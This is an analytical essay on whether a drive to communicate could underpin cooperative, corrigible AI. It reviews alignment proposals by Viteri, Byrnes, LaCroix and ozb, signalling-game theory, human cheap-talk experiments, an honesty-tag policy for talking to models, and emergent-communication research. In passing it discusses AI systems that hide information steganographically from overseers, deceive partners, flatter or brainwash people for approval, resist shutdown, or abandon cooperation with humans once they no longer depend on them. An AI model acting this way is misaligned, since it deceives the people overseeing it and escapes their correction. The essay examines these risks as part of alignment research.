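# Communicative responsiveness as a basis for cooperative AI

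## The proposal and what it would have to show

Communicative responsiveness is a drive to notice when another agent is trying to communicate, to respond, and to learn the code it uses. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, see this drive or something close to it as a basis for AI that works well with people and other AI.

Suppose a robot is unloading a lorry when a dock worker walks up, and the two share no language. One of the crates holds glass, and the worker wants the robot to leave it alone. She slaps the crate twice, holds up a flat hand and looks at the robot. A robot built only to clear the lorry registers an obstacle and steers around her. A responsive robot treats the slaps and the raised hand as a message before it knows what they mean. It stops, reaches slowly towards the crate, and waits to see whether she repeats the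 gesture. If she does, it backs off, and from then on the gesture means "not this one". The two now have a protocol, a shared mapping between messages and what they mean or call for.

An agent can have some parts of this drive without the rest. The robot heeds the worker's signal, meaning that the signal changes what it does. It learns the protocol and checks its understanding by reaching and waiting. It infers what she wants by assuming that she chose her signal to be understood, which researchers call a communication prior. It also accepts correction, giving up a crate that it had a reason to move. Accepting correction is most of what people hope the drive will produce, so including it in the definition assumes the result. The open question is whether an agent with the other parts tends to acquire this one.

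Responsiveness is distinct from talkativeness, obedience and altruism. A robot that announced its every move and never changed course would be talkative but unresponsive. A responsive robot might understand the worker perfectly without simply obeying, and signal back that the glass has to come off first because it is blocking the door. Altruism concerns whose welfare an agent cares about, and a con artist can be responsive without it. He notices every signal his victim gives, answers warmly and picks up her way of talking, all in order to rob her. The word "drive" matters because the con artist will stop answering when it no longer benefits him, whereas an agent with a drive to answer finds answering worthwhile in itself.

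### What the drive should produce

The proposal's advocates hope it will produce cooperation, corrigibility and helpfulness. Cooperation means acting so that all parties do better than if each pursued only its own gain. Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by the people entitled to order it, without resisting or steering them. Helpfulness means serving a person's actual aims, which may differ from what they literally say or approve of in the moment.

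An agent can easily have one of these properties without the others. A purchasing agent is corrigible if it halts as soon as its principal (the person or body whose instructions it is supposed to follow) tells it to. The same agent may still order ten thousand chairs because its principal typed an extra zero, and may cheat every supplier it deals with. Conversely, an agent that bargains fairly and understands its principal's aims may still resist being switched off because that would interrupt useful work.

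### Some terms from machine learning and information theory

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with higher reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each situation. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. To train one on human preferences, developers have people choose the preferred answer from each of many pairs, train a second model to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the reward.

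Information theory supplies a way to measure how much a message conveys. Before the worker's signal, the robot thinks each of the eight crates equally likely to be the one she means. Its uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A slap on one crate removes all 3 bits, while a vague wave towards half of the lorry removes only 1. Mutual information is the average reduction over all the situations and messages that may occur:

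$$I(X;M) = H(X) - H(X \mid M)$$

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about the situation X before the message M, and H(X | M) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If Q holds the robot's beliefs before the slap and P its beliefs after it, the KL divergence is again 3 bits. The divergence is the same if the worker slaps the wrong crate and the robot trusts her, even though the robot's new belief is false. Developers also use KL divergence in preference training, as a penalty that keeps the new policy near the original model.

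### Raising a model by conversation

In *Conversationism*, the alignment researcher Scott Viteri proposes building AI around two-way exchange. Viteri argues that raising a child with only a yes/no signal would convey very little and would be unkind, and that preference training does much the same to a model. Viteri would instead start with a small "toddler" language model and train it to predict its conversations with a few chosen parents. Later the model could ask to read parts of the internet or to talk with a wider, less vetted group. At school age it would talk with language models of similar ability. Eventually the public would pay to talk to it, and it would spend some of the money on conversations it chooses. Because good parents are expensive, Viteri suggests a stand-in trained on high-quality parenting scripts. Parents would also attach a secret code to their messages so that nobody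 else could pose as a parent.

Viteri came to this proposal after trying to translate between the internal states of a human and a machine. That attempt ran into steganography, the hiding of one message inside another. A pair of translators that must convert a machine's state into human terms and back can score perfectly by hiding the machine's information in beliefs the human never uses, such as a belief about the position of a moon of Jupiter. Viteri found no remedy within that scheme and moved on to mutual prediction, in which each side learns to read and write to the other. Mutual prediction has the same problem, because two agents can get better and better at exchanging information through a code that a third party, or even one of the two, does not fully understand.

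In *Nature < Nurture for AIs* and the discussion beneath it, Viteri gives an argument from selection for expecting conversation to produce good values, and not merely good conversation. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Few kinds of mind work well. The most competent AI systems share nearly the same architecture, and accurate image classifiers tend to form the same internal features, such as curve detectors.
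2. Values are built out of concepts, so the pressure that makes concepts converge should act on values too. Even a machine bent on making paperclips must have the concept of a paperclip.
3. Great technical power takes cooperation in large groups. Octopuses that had invented modern AI would first have needed chip factories, worldwide supply chains and some way of agreeing on prices.
4. Cooperation in larger groups takes communication in larger groups. An agent can safely cooperate with its own copy, but trust gets harder to sustain where many parties are involved and one defector can ruin everything.
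5. Communication grows over time, from language through printing to the internet and AI, and competition grows with it. Competition favours systems whose parts cooperate, because they waste less energy.
6. Cooperation with ever larger groups looks much like the moral progress that people describe as a widening moral circle. Competition therefore selects for something close to human values.

The step from shared concepts to shared values is weak, because two people can have all the same concepts and want opposite things. Viteri answers that selection also affects which concepts a mind cares about. That may be so, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that selection favours caring about others. Viteri acknowledges that the link between large-scale cooperation and human values is missing. A civilisation of paperclip-makers might coordinate superbly, but it might do so against everyone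 outside it, which could well include humans.

Viteri measures communication by how many times a message halves the receiver's uncertainty, so a lie that the receiver believes scores as well as the truth. Viteri's safeguard is a "kindergarten" of language models, in which each would learn to predict its own stream of text while exchanging messages with others whose streams overlap with it. The others would stop talking to a model that lied or wasted words, and it would lose information it needed, but this works only if they can tell when a model is doing so.

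Viteri also concedes that selection for niceness will "mostly kick in after the singularity", the point at which machine intelligence outruns human control. This matters more for safety than any of these gaps. Computers are so much faster than brains, Viteri argues, that an AI could destroy people before it was especially well adapted. Such an AI would become smart before it became wise, and would later regret having killed people. Viteri therefore asks alignment researchers to ensure that AI gains wisdom before power. If Viteri is right, selection cannot protect anyone alive now, and the case for communicative AI depends on whether training can make an AI nice before it is able to destroy people.

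### The sociopath objection

Steven Byrnes, a Boston researcher who works on AI safety and the algorithms of the brain, criticized the argument in a long exchange beneath the essay. Much of the exchange concerned where a wish to communicate would come from. Byrnes suggested that a chess program placed in a loving home, with a wrapper that makes it wander until it finds a chessboard, would play against itself for ten years and learn nothing about people. Children talk and play, Byrnes argued, because something in their brains makes them want to. A model that only predicts text has the same problem as the chess program, in Byrnes's view. It will say "I'm hungry" where other people would say it, and it will ignore any hunger signal of its own because that signal does not help it predict anyone. Byrnes also pointed to Nicaraguan Sign Language, a grammatical language created by people who had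 never been exposed to one. Viteri replied that agents in an interactive loop could probably invent a language too, and that the programmer could intervene lightly, shaping the loop in which the AI interacts with its environment rather than its individual actions.

Byrnes's objection that bears most directly on values was that he had known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who "communicated as much as anybody, indeed probably more than average". Viteri answered that if such people do nothing that reduces the communication around them, there is nothing wrong with them, and that if they lie and hurt people, selection will remove them to the extent that they do. Byrnes pointed out that selection has not removed sociopaths from the human species. Viteri granted that it is hard to know which traits improve communication across a whole group, "which makes my theory conveniently hard to test".

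Byrnes then imagined an AI with a brain identical to a sociopath's, raised in a human-like body by a loving family, and argued that it would grow up to be a sociopath. Viteri did not dispute this, but added that such an AI would not last long in the world, though it might last long enough to destroy humanity. He narrowed his claim to say that upbringing matters more than design above some level of competence. Byrnes doubted that as well, citing William Shockley, a brilliant physicist and company founder who was vindictive and a notorious racist.

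Byrnes has the stronger argument here. Viteri's reply shifts from the agent's own communication to communication in the group around it, and only the first is something anyone could build into a machine. In Viteri's picture, other people restrain the sociopath by discovering what he is doing and excluding him. A defender of the drive can still answer that sociopaths are skilled at communicating but perhaps have no drive to do it for its own sake. But a developer would then have to tell the skill from the drive by observing behaviour, and a deceiver at his most convincing behaves just like a friend.

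### Social drives in the reward function

Byrnes writes about a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does. What it finds rewarding will still matter three or thirty years into its life, and he has since tried to say what it should find rewarding. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his picture of the brain, in which one system learns from experience and another, mostly hardwired, sets the rewards that determine what the first one learns. On this view, a drive is a term in the reward function, and programmers can choose it.

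*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) identifies two human drives worth adapting. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant for a person to think that a friend feels good, and Approval Reward does the same when the friend is thinking about that person. According to *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025), Approval Reward is strongest when two people are interacting and attending to each other, much like the robot and the dock worker. Byrnes would probably also reward the AI somewhat for simply paying attention to people.

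Neither drive is safe by itself. A powerful AI with sympathy alone might put everyone on a heroin drip. The drive for approval counters this through pride and respect for other people's preferences, but an AI that wants approval now will flatter people, and one that wants it eventually may brainwash them. Byrnes also worries that human decency depends partly on the chance of getting caught, which would vanish for an AI far more powerful than anyone around it. After weighing the pessimistic and optimistic cases, he concludes that some motives would survive such an imbalance, but only in a particular setup.

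Byrnes observes that seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest, because other people react at once to the impression one makes. This counts against raising a model by conversation, since a model that trains on predicting its parents' replies is training on just those reactions. He therefore looks for a counterweight that does not depend on the listener, and suggests an innate dislike of confusion, which in people like himself seems to grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. The result would be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that tells people what they do not want to hear. The plan keeps a social drive in the design but does not give it the main role. Byrnes expects even this plan to fail, but prefers it because the others look worse to him.

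### Language as a necessary condition

The philosopher Travis LaCroix, by contrast, argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024) that AI systems cannot be robustly aligned with human values unless they can communicate linguistically. He says outright that language is not enough, since people have it and often fail to align their values.

LaCroix's main argument starts from the principal–agent problem in economics, which can arise whenever one party acts on another's behalf. He holds that the main cause is unequal information rather than conflicting interests. If the agent had no private information, the principal could write a contract that controlled it perfectly, however much their goals differed. The problem can also arise when their goals match exactly. For example, if the principal picks a number and both receive a payoff when the agent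 guesses it, the agent will still usually guess wrong without a message.

*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022), an earlier draft, sets out the remaining steps. Value alignment has the same structure as a principal–agent problem, so it too is mainly a problem of unequal information. Solving such a problem requires some ability to transfer information, and more complex problems require a richer ability. Language is uniquely rich because speakers can combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of new expressions, whose meaning depends on the parts and their arrangement. Solving sufficiently complex alignment problems therefore requires language.

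LaCroix's second argument is that developers fix an AI system's objective in advance, while human values shift. A system might instead infer what people want by watching them, but many different goals can explain the same behaviour. Asking people is faster and less ambiguous. LaCroix thought that the language models of 2024 produced form without meaning, but his argument does not depend on this, since he allows that a merely functional understanding might be enough for some of these problems.

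The number game is convincing, and the robot with the glass has the same problem, since it can have goodwill and still not know which crate is the right one. The contract result is less convincing. It holds in an idealised economic model, as LaCroix acknowledges, and it assumes a principal who can enforce the contract, which is what people fear losing with a very capable AI. His definition of the alignment problem also lists a misaligned objective as a source of trouble separate from unequal information. Engineers could also reduce that inequality without language if they could read a system's goals from its internal workings.

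More importantly, LaCroix argues for a capacity to communicate, which an agent could have without using. A job applicant can speak the employer's language fluently and still hide his lack of skill. To close the information gap, the agent must also be willing to share what it knows, and a drive to communicate would have to supply that willingness.

### Agents among unequals

*Half-baked alignment idea*, a forum post by ozb, proposes training this willingness by placing agents in a society that rewards it. Agents of very different intelligence learn by reinforcement in a shared world, where each can expect to meet a smarter one eventually. They must cooperate to secure food, and a group of weaker agents can defeat a strong one. The most successful strategy should be tit-for-tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and betrayal with betrayal, with a bias towards cooperation. An agent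 would then respect less intelligent agents because it wants more intelligent ones to respect it.

The fuller version, *More thoughts resulting from my previous post*, lets agents message one another and combines a language model with a small reinforcement learner called the "conscience". Some agents stand for humans and cannot be copied, and every agent loses reward when one of them dies. An agent's worth depends on whether it can respond to incentives, communicate its intentions and behave predictably, rather than on its intelligence.

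Commenters raised the usual objection to schemes of this kind: training rewards agents for convincing others that they cooperate, which encourages an arms race in deception. One predicted a balance with a stable share of rogues, some caught and some not. ozb thought this sounded right but argued that the balance could still be better than any plausible alternative. Another commenter expected an AI to stop behaving well once it noticed that it could do well in the real world without humans. ozb replied by proposing to keep the conscience fixed after training while the rest of the system went on learning. But ozb also named as a key danger that good treatment of fellow agents might not carry over to people, and fixing the conscience would not help if it had learned to treat only fellow agents well. The posts describe a design but report no experiments.

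### Three readings of "foundation"

Calling communicative responsiveness a foundation for cooperative AI can mean that it is sufficient, necessary, or useful as one component. Viteri's long-run argument comes closest to sufficiency. LaCroix defends a necessity claim, but it is about language, not a drive. LaCroix's weaker fallback position is that language is at least highly valuable. Byrnes and ozb treat responsiveness to others as one component among several.

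Each reading calls for different evidence. A single agent that has the drive in full and still exploits its partners would refute sufficiency, and Byrnes's sociopaths come close to being such an agent. A single case of cooperation without communication would refute necessity, and Viteri's own essay contains one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two copies of the same agent can cooperate in this situation simply because each knows that the other will reason as it does. LaCroix can reply that this is not *robust* alignment, but only if he can define "robust" without referring to language. Showing that the drive is a useful ingredient would require comparing otherwise identical agents with and without it, and measuring how much better or worse those with it treat their partners.

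The verdict may also differ among the hoped-for results. An agent can hardly be helpful without some of this drive, or a good substitute for it, because it cannot serve aims it has not understood. But it may need none of the drive to accept being switched off, since even a lamp, which has no such drive, does not resist being switched off.

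## When it pays to send honest messages and to believe them

How much an agent should trust a message depends on what the sender stands to gain from it. Game theorists have worked out how much honest communication remains possible as the two sides' interests diverge, starting with the case where both want exactly the same thing.

### Signals between allies

The philosopher David Lewis described that case in 1969, and Skyrms (2008) uses it in *Signals* to ask how meaning could arise by chance. Suppose the glass is equally likely to be in the left crate or the right one. The dock worker knows which, but the robot does not. She can whistle or clap, and neither sound means anything yet. The robot hears the sound and leaves one crate alone. Both score 1 if the robot spares the glass and 0 otherwise.

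If the worker whistles for left and claps for right, and the robot interprets the sounds that way, they succeed every time. Lewis called such a pair of habits a signalling system. Swapping the two sounds works equally well, so their meanings are a matter of convention. But the worker might also make sounds at random while the robot ignores them and always spares the left crate. They then succeed half the time. Game theorists call this outcome babbling. Consistent signals wouldn't help while the robot ignores them, and neither would listening while the sounds are random. Babbling is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

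Very simple learners can escape from babbling. Suppose the worker has an urn for each crate, holding one "whistle" ball and one "clap" ball, and the robot has an urn for each sound, holding one "left" ball and one "right" ball. The worker draws from the urn for the relevant crate, the robot draws from the urn for the sound it hears, and each acts on the ball it draws. After a success, each puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. A few chance successes can make one kind of ball more common in an urn, so that its owner's choices become more predictable and the other learner can adapt to them. Skyrms reports a proof that with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process reaches a signalling system with probability 1. In simulations with three states and only two signals, the learners still succeed two times in three, which is the best possible rate.

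Meaningful signals evolve more easily when the glass is equally likely to be in either crate. If it is in the left crate nine times out of ten, a robot that ignores the worker and always spares the left crate succeeds 90% of the time, while one that follows random sounds succeeds only half the time. Evolving populations can then get stuck in babbling, where signals carry no information. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms recalls his 1996 claim that the emergence of meaning is "a moral certainty" and asks how far it generalises.

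A drive to treat sounds as messages could help here. If the odds are equal, the robot loses nothing by responding to the whistle, and once it responds consistently, the worker has a reason to whistle consistently. If the odds are unequal, the robot does worse by responding until she catches on, and an agent that cared only about protecting the glass would give up.

### A sender who wants slightly more

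The interests of sender and receiver usually differ at least a little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and may want a different action from the one the receiver would choose. The messages are cheap talk, which has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked.

Take a surveyor who inspects a roof and an owner who decides how much of it to repair. Wear runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The owner wants the repair to match the wear exactly. The surveyor, whose brother is the roofer, wants 0.1 more. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the repair y and their own ideal, so for wear w:

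$$L_{\text{owner}} = (y-w)^2, \qquad L_{\text{surveyor}} = (y-w-0.1)^2$$

Exact reports cannot last. If the owner believed them, a surveyor who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. An owner who knew this would subtract 0.1. The surveyor would then add more to make up for it, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

A coarser vocabulary can survive. Suppose she says "light" for wear below some boundary a, and "heavy" for wear above it. On hearing "light", the owner does best to repair the midpoint, a/2. On hearing "heavy", he does best to repair (1 + a)/2. At the boundary itself the surveyor must be indifferent between the two words, so her ideal repair there has to lie halfway between the two repairs:

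$$a + 0.1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{a}{2} + \tfrac{1+a}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad a = 0.3$$

"Light" therefore leads to a repair of 0.15 and "heavy" to one of 0.65. A surveyor who finds wear of 0.2 wants a repair of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully reports "light" out of self-interest.

By the same reasoning, each band of wear must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three bands would need more than 1.2 on a scale of length 1, so there is no room for a third word. With two words and a bias of b, the boundary between them lies at 1/2 − 2b, which reaches 0 when b is 0.25. With a bias that large or larger, she would say "heavy" whatever she saw, and the owner would learn nothing.

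This leaves both sides worse off than complete honesty would. Without any report, the owner's average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, and the surveyor's is 0.093. Two honest words reduce these losses to 0.031 and 0.041. Complete honesty would reduce them to 0 and 0.01, so the surveyor would gain if, before climbing the ladder, she could commit to telling the truth.

A gullible owner would also do better than a shrewd one. If he simply repaired whatever she reported, he would never be off by more than 0.1, and his average loss would be at most 0.01. A shrewd owner cannot get this result, because he will want to subtract 0.1 from her figure, and she knows it. A built-in readiness to believe her would stop him from subtracting it. This is an argument for a drive to heed others when interests are similar. It fails when they differ widely, because at a bias of 0.4 he would lose more by believing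 her than by ignoring her.

### Making lies expensive

Honest signals can survive a sharper conflict if they cost liars more than they cost honest senders. A gazelle that sees a cheetah sometimes leaps high into the air on stiff legs, which a weak gazelle could hardly afford to do. If V is the value of being left alone, the leap is a reliable sign of strength as long as

$$c_{\text{strong}} < V < c_{\text{weak}}$$

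where c is the cost of leaping. Such signals waste effort and can express very little. Where people can check claims afterwards, a cheaper arrangement is to leave honest messages free and charge only for lies. If a lie gains the liar g, and a liar faces a fine F with probability q, lying stops paying once qF exceeds g. A conscience can do the same work as a fine.

A cost too small to make everyone honest may still make messages informative. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik models senders whose costs rise the further they stray from the truth. They inflate their claims, and some at the top all make the highest possible claim, but lower claims can still carry information. *Communication without common interest* (2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which people still communicated partially, even though the cost of signalling was not enough to align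 the two sides' interests.

### Handshakes and mimics

The models so far concern facts that one side knows and the other does not, but cooperation often depends on what each side is about to do. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms explains in *The Stag Hunt* that the rational choice in this game depends on what a player believes the other will choose, whereas a player who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma accepts less than he could have had.

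Evolutionary models show how much difference this makes to talk before play. They let a strategy spread in proportion to how far it outperforms the average. If p(A) is the share of the population that plays strategy A, U(A) is that strategy's average payoff and Ū is the average payoff of everyone, then

$$\frac{dp(A)}{dt} = p(A)\,\big[U(A) - \bar{U}\big]$$

In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) introduced a mutant into a population where everyone hunts hare, or everyone defects. The mutants, called "secret handshakers", make a costless sign that nobody else makes. They cooperate with anyone who makes it too and otherwise behave like the rest of the population. A mimic makes the sign but still hunts hare or defects. With typical payoffs, the encounters turn out as follows.

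| Encounter | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the original population | 3 each | 1 each |
| Handshaker and one of the original population | 3 each | 1 each |
| Two handshakers | 4 each | 3 each |
| Mimic and handshaker | mimic 3, handshaker 0 | mimic 5, handshaker 0 |

In both games, handshakers lose nothing against the original population and gain when they meet each other, so they spread. In the stag hunt they are then safe, because a mimic earns 3 in a population where everyone else earns 4. Cheap talk therefore establishes cooperation in this game without any need for goodwill. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mimic earns 5 where a handshaker earns 3, so mimics take over. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes how mutants who defect without making the sign then return the population to its original state, completing the cycle.

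The cycle can favour cooperators. Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, calculated how much time a finite population spends in each state and found that having more possible signals helps cooperators, plausibly because they can switch to a new signal before mimics find it. Cheap talk can also sustain cooperation when players interact only with their neighbours, as in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025). But in that model, deliberating over a partner's signal lowers a player's payoff, and if the reduction is large, the players who deliberate die out, leaving an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

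In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), even costly signals bring only some players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators can still be exploited, while nearly everyone cooperates in the stag hunt. Mutual defection rises when selection becomes too strong. That should worry developers who optimise agents hard for their own reward. Learning agents of this kind also often fail to make any use of cheap talk.

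### What happens when people talk

People cooperate after cheap talk far more than selfish players would. The evidence comes from experiments on social dilemmas, games that include the prisoner's dilemma and versions of it for larger groups. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) pooled decades of these experiments. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) cites Sally's meta-analysis and a later one by the psychologist Daniel Balliet as showing that cooperation rises by an average of 40 percentage points when people can meet and talk.

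Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effect sizes and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average (d = 1.01). If cooperativeness follows a bell curve, the average person who talked was more cooperative than about 84% of those who did not. Face-to-face discussion had an effect of 1.21, compared with 0.46 for written messages. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, compared nine features of social dilemmas across six decades of research and found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation most. However, according to *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), laboratory studies consistently find that the boost from communication in one-shot games fades over time unless the interactions are repeated.

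Researchers disagree about why talking increases cooperation. It might help people understand the game, make them feel like a group, let them judge each other's character, or lead them to make promises. He and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes with 334 people in Amsterdam, who played a prisoner's dilemma once. Mutual cooperation paid 8 each and mutual defection 4 each, while a lone defector got 12 and the other player got nothing. Among people who met their partner only after choosing, 21% cooperated. Meeting silently for ten seconds beforehand made little difference. Two minutes of conversation raised the rate to 43%, even though the rules banned any statement that could turn out to be a lie, such as a promise. Unrestricted conversation raised it to 77%. Players who had shown themselves to be selfish in a separate test cooperated much less than the others when nobody could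 talk first, but the difference shrank or vanished when people could.

He and colleagues attribute about 74% of the total gain to recognising cooperative partners and 26% to the binding force of promises. This split understates the effect of promises. Allowing promises accounts for 34 of the 56 points gained, and much of this is counted as recognition because promises helped people identify cooperative partners, which was possible only because most people kept their word.

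Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, tested whether communication increases cooperation among 216 villagers in northern Namibia. Each member of a group of four received ten coins and could put any number into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally, so contributors got back only half a coin for each coin they put in. The average contribution was 3.31 coins without communication, 4.14 after a chat about farming before anyone had heard of the game, and 5.46 after a discussion of the game itself. The increase from the farming chat alone was not statistically significant in the simple comparison. In groups made up entirely of friends and family, neither kind of talk had a significant effect.

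Better understanding does not explain the Namibian result, because although discussing the game helped people understand it, those who misunderstood it contributed more. Talk also did not change what the villagers expected from one another, although Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024), in *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?*, found that it made players of a prisoner's dilemma more optimistic about their partners. Group feeling seems to play a minor part. *Encouraging cooperation* reports that merely sorting people into groups has a real but weak effect, and that working together on an unrelated task that matters has a stronger one, because it brings cooperative norms to mind. Promises and agreement are therefore the best-supported explanation, but simply stating an intention may not be enough. Hoenow and Pourviseh review experiments in which players could only announce how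 much they meant to contribute, and these announcements did not help and in one experiment lowered contributions.

Researchers also disagree about how well people can spot a cheat. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* concludes that people cannot do so from small talk. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three studies, reanalysed all known replications of a classic experiment, and found that people predict a partner's choice better than chance after a short meeting. People in the classic experiment knew that the game was coming, which may have given them more evidence than small talk does.

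These results give only limited reason to expect that talk will make machines cooperate. Talk works among people who mostly dislike breaking their word and whose faces and voices reveal something about their intentions. Written messages have less than half the effect of face-to-face talk, and they are all that an AI system communicating by text can use. Separate experiments are needed to test whether language-model agents keep their promises in such dilemmas.

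### Promises to a machine

People may also need an AI system to believe them. A company might want to offer a model with its own goals some benefit in return for help, but the model would have good reason to suspect a trick. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that people routinely lie to models to test them, that developers control most of what a model sees, and that no law protects a model against fraud. The draft builds on a proposal by Lukas Finnveden.

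The draft gives an imaginary developer, MAGMA, a pair of "honesty tags". MAGMA promises never to intentionally deceive a model in a statement between the tags, with two exceptions. The text used for a model's initial training may contain the tags alongside falsehoods, so that the model learns what people have actually written about the tags. MAGMA may also test certain models with false tagged statements if it has trained those models not to trust the tags.

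The tags are meant to show that a message is authentic, and much of the draft deals with preventing imitations. MAGMA would filter the tags out of everything its customers type, let only designated administrators use them, and train models to distinguish them from close copies. It would use them rarely, log every use, and publish a quarterly report on whether it had followed the policy. Outside the tags, researchers could still deceive models in experiments, as long as the model knew about the policy and kept it in mind where it mattered. They should not make false offers of cooperation to a model that doesn't know the policy, for instance because it believes another company made it, except in some tests of whether it can withstand any input. MAGMA would also keep the weights of its deployed models so that it could later compensate any that were harmed by helping it.

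Filters keep outsiders from faking the tags, but MAGMA could still lie. The draft makes lying riskier by encouraging whistleblowers and making the company's record public, and Forethought mentions a variant in which MAGMA would sign a contract to pay penalties for violations. The model has to take even these safeguards partly on trust, because MAGMA selects the model's training data. One suggested remedy is to keep the tag secret and publish a hash of it, a fingerprint that can confirm the tag without revealing it. But a model cannot easily check a hash without external tools, and MAGMA could fake what those tools return. Forethought thinks it plausible that advanced models will be able to tell real online discussion of the policy from a fabrication. It presents the draft as a starting point for research.

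The honesty policy also interferes with some useful experiments, because they require a model to be thoroughly confused about its situation, and a model that keeps the policy in mind won't be. But every insincere offer made in an experiment gives later models a reason to doubt sincere ones.

### Whether cooperation or communication comes first

Viteri argues from selection that communication leads to cooperation. The psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes the opposite order for humans. In *Origins of Human Communication* (2008), he argues that human communication began with pointing and miming among people who were already working together for shared benefit. On this view, a pointing finger means almost nothing by itself, so the onlooker has to assume that the other person is trying to help and then work out how.

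Tomasello's evidence comes largely from comparing apes with children. When a person points at the container that hides food, chimpanzees usually fail to infer that the food is there. When the person instead strains to reach the container, as if to get the food first, the chimpanzees do infer it. They can evidently read intentions, but seem not to expect anyone to inform them in order to help them. Human infants of about twelve months will point out an object that an adult is looking for. The contrast is not absolute, since field experiments have found that wild chimpanzees call more on seeing a snake when their companions have not noticed it.

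In their essays of 1978 and 1984, the zoologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins start from conflicts of interest and treat a signal as a way for one animal to get another to act to the signaller's advantage. An anglerfish's lure, for example, gives prey no true information but draws them close enough to eat. Receivers evolve to see through such signals and to predict what the signaller will do, and signallers evolve to exploit these predictions. Krebs and Dawkins allow for cooperation as a special case. They expect signals to shrink to "conspiratorial whispers" when both sides gain from the message, because nobody needs persuading, and to become loud and repetitive, like advertising, when interests conflict.

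If Tomasello is right, an agent needs a wish to help before a developer instils a drive to communicate. Without that wish, it would probably ask fluently for what it wants and volunteer little. Training on human conversation might supply the wish, since the people who wrote the text had cooperative habits, but Byrnes's objection is that an agent can predict helpful remarks without wanting to help. If Krebs and Dawkins are right, the drive to communicate is also a liability. An agent that must answer gives others a way to influence its behaviour, and one that is eager to learn its partner's code becomes better at exploiting that partner.

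The stag hunt is the best case for putting communication first. Hunters who don't care about each other, but who each need the other's help to catch a stag, can agree to cooperate and then have no reason to stop. An AI system that depends on people may be in a similar position. If it later becomes able to get what it wants without them, the payoffs change, and the earlier agreement doesn't oblige it to keep sharing the gains.

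## Training agents to signal and to listen

Skyrms's urn learners move beyond babbling by chance, in a game where they can only signal and respond. Agents with more options often never start communicating. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to overcome this problem in neural networks, in some cases by adding an incentive to communicate to the training objective.

This work studies emergent communication, in which learning agents develop protocols without being told what their symbols mean. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a typical game. A sender network sees two photographs, such as a dog and a car, with one marked as the target. It sends a single symbol to a receiver network, which sees the same photographs in random order and points to one. Both get a reward if the receiver points to the target. After many rounds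 the two usually have a working code, though not always one that a person would recognise. One pair trained on photographs could communicate almost as well about blobs of random noise, so its symbols probably encoded comparisons of shallow visual features rather than concepts like "dog" or "car".

Most of these experiments predate capable language models, which learn a human language before deployment and seldom need to invent one. But an agent with a language still needs a reason to tell others what it knows and to act on what it hears, and the older experiments isolate that reason unusually well.

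### Signals that nobody heeds

Agents may send messages without communicating. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling (sending different messages in different situations) from positive listening (acting differently depending on the message received). In the paper's experiments, two agents exchanged messages without penalty, chose actions at the same time, and received rewards from a table that both could see. When the table stayed the same from round to round, the agents never learned to communicate. When the researchers randomized the rewards in the table each round, each agent's message began to predict its own next action, as if the agents were announcing their plans.

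The researchers then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random symbol before it arrived. The announcements appeared anyway. In the smallest games, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action was 0.198 with scrambled messages and 0.202 with intact ones. The announcements were a by-product of the network's design. The same layers fed both the action and the message. Those layers had to sort situations by what the agent was about to do in order to choose an action, so the message reflected that sorting too. When the researchers gave messages a network of their own, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

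Lowe and colleagues measured listening by changing the message while holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the partner's choice changed. In 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest, the choice hardly changed. The partner could already predict the sender's action from the reward table, so it learned nothing new from the message.

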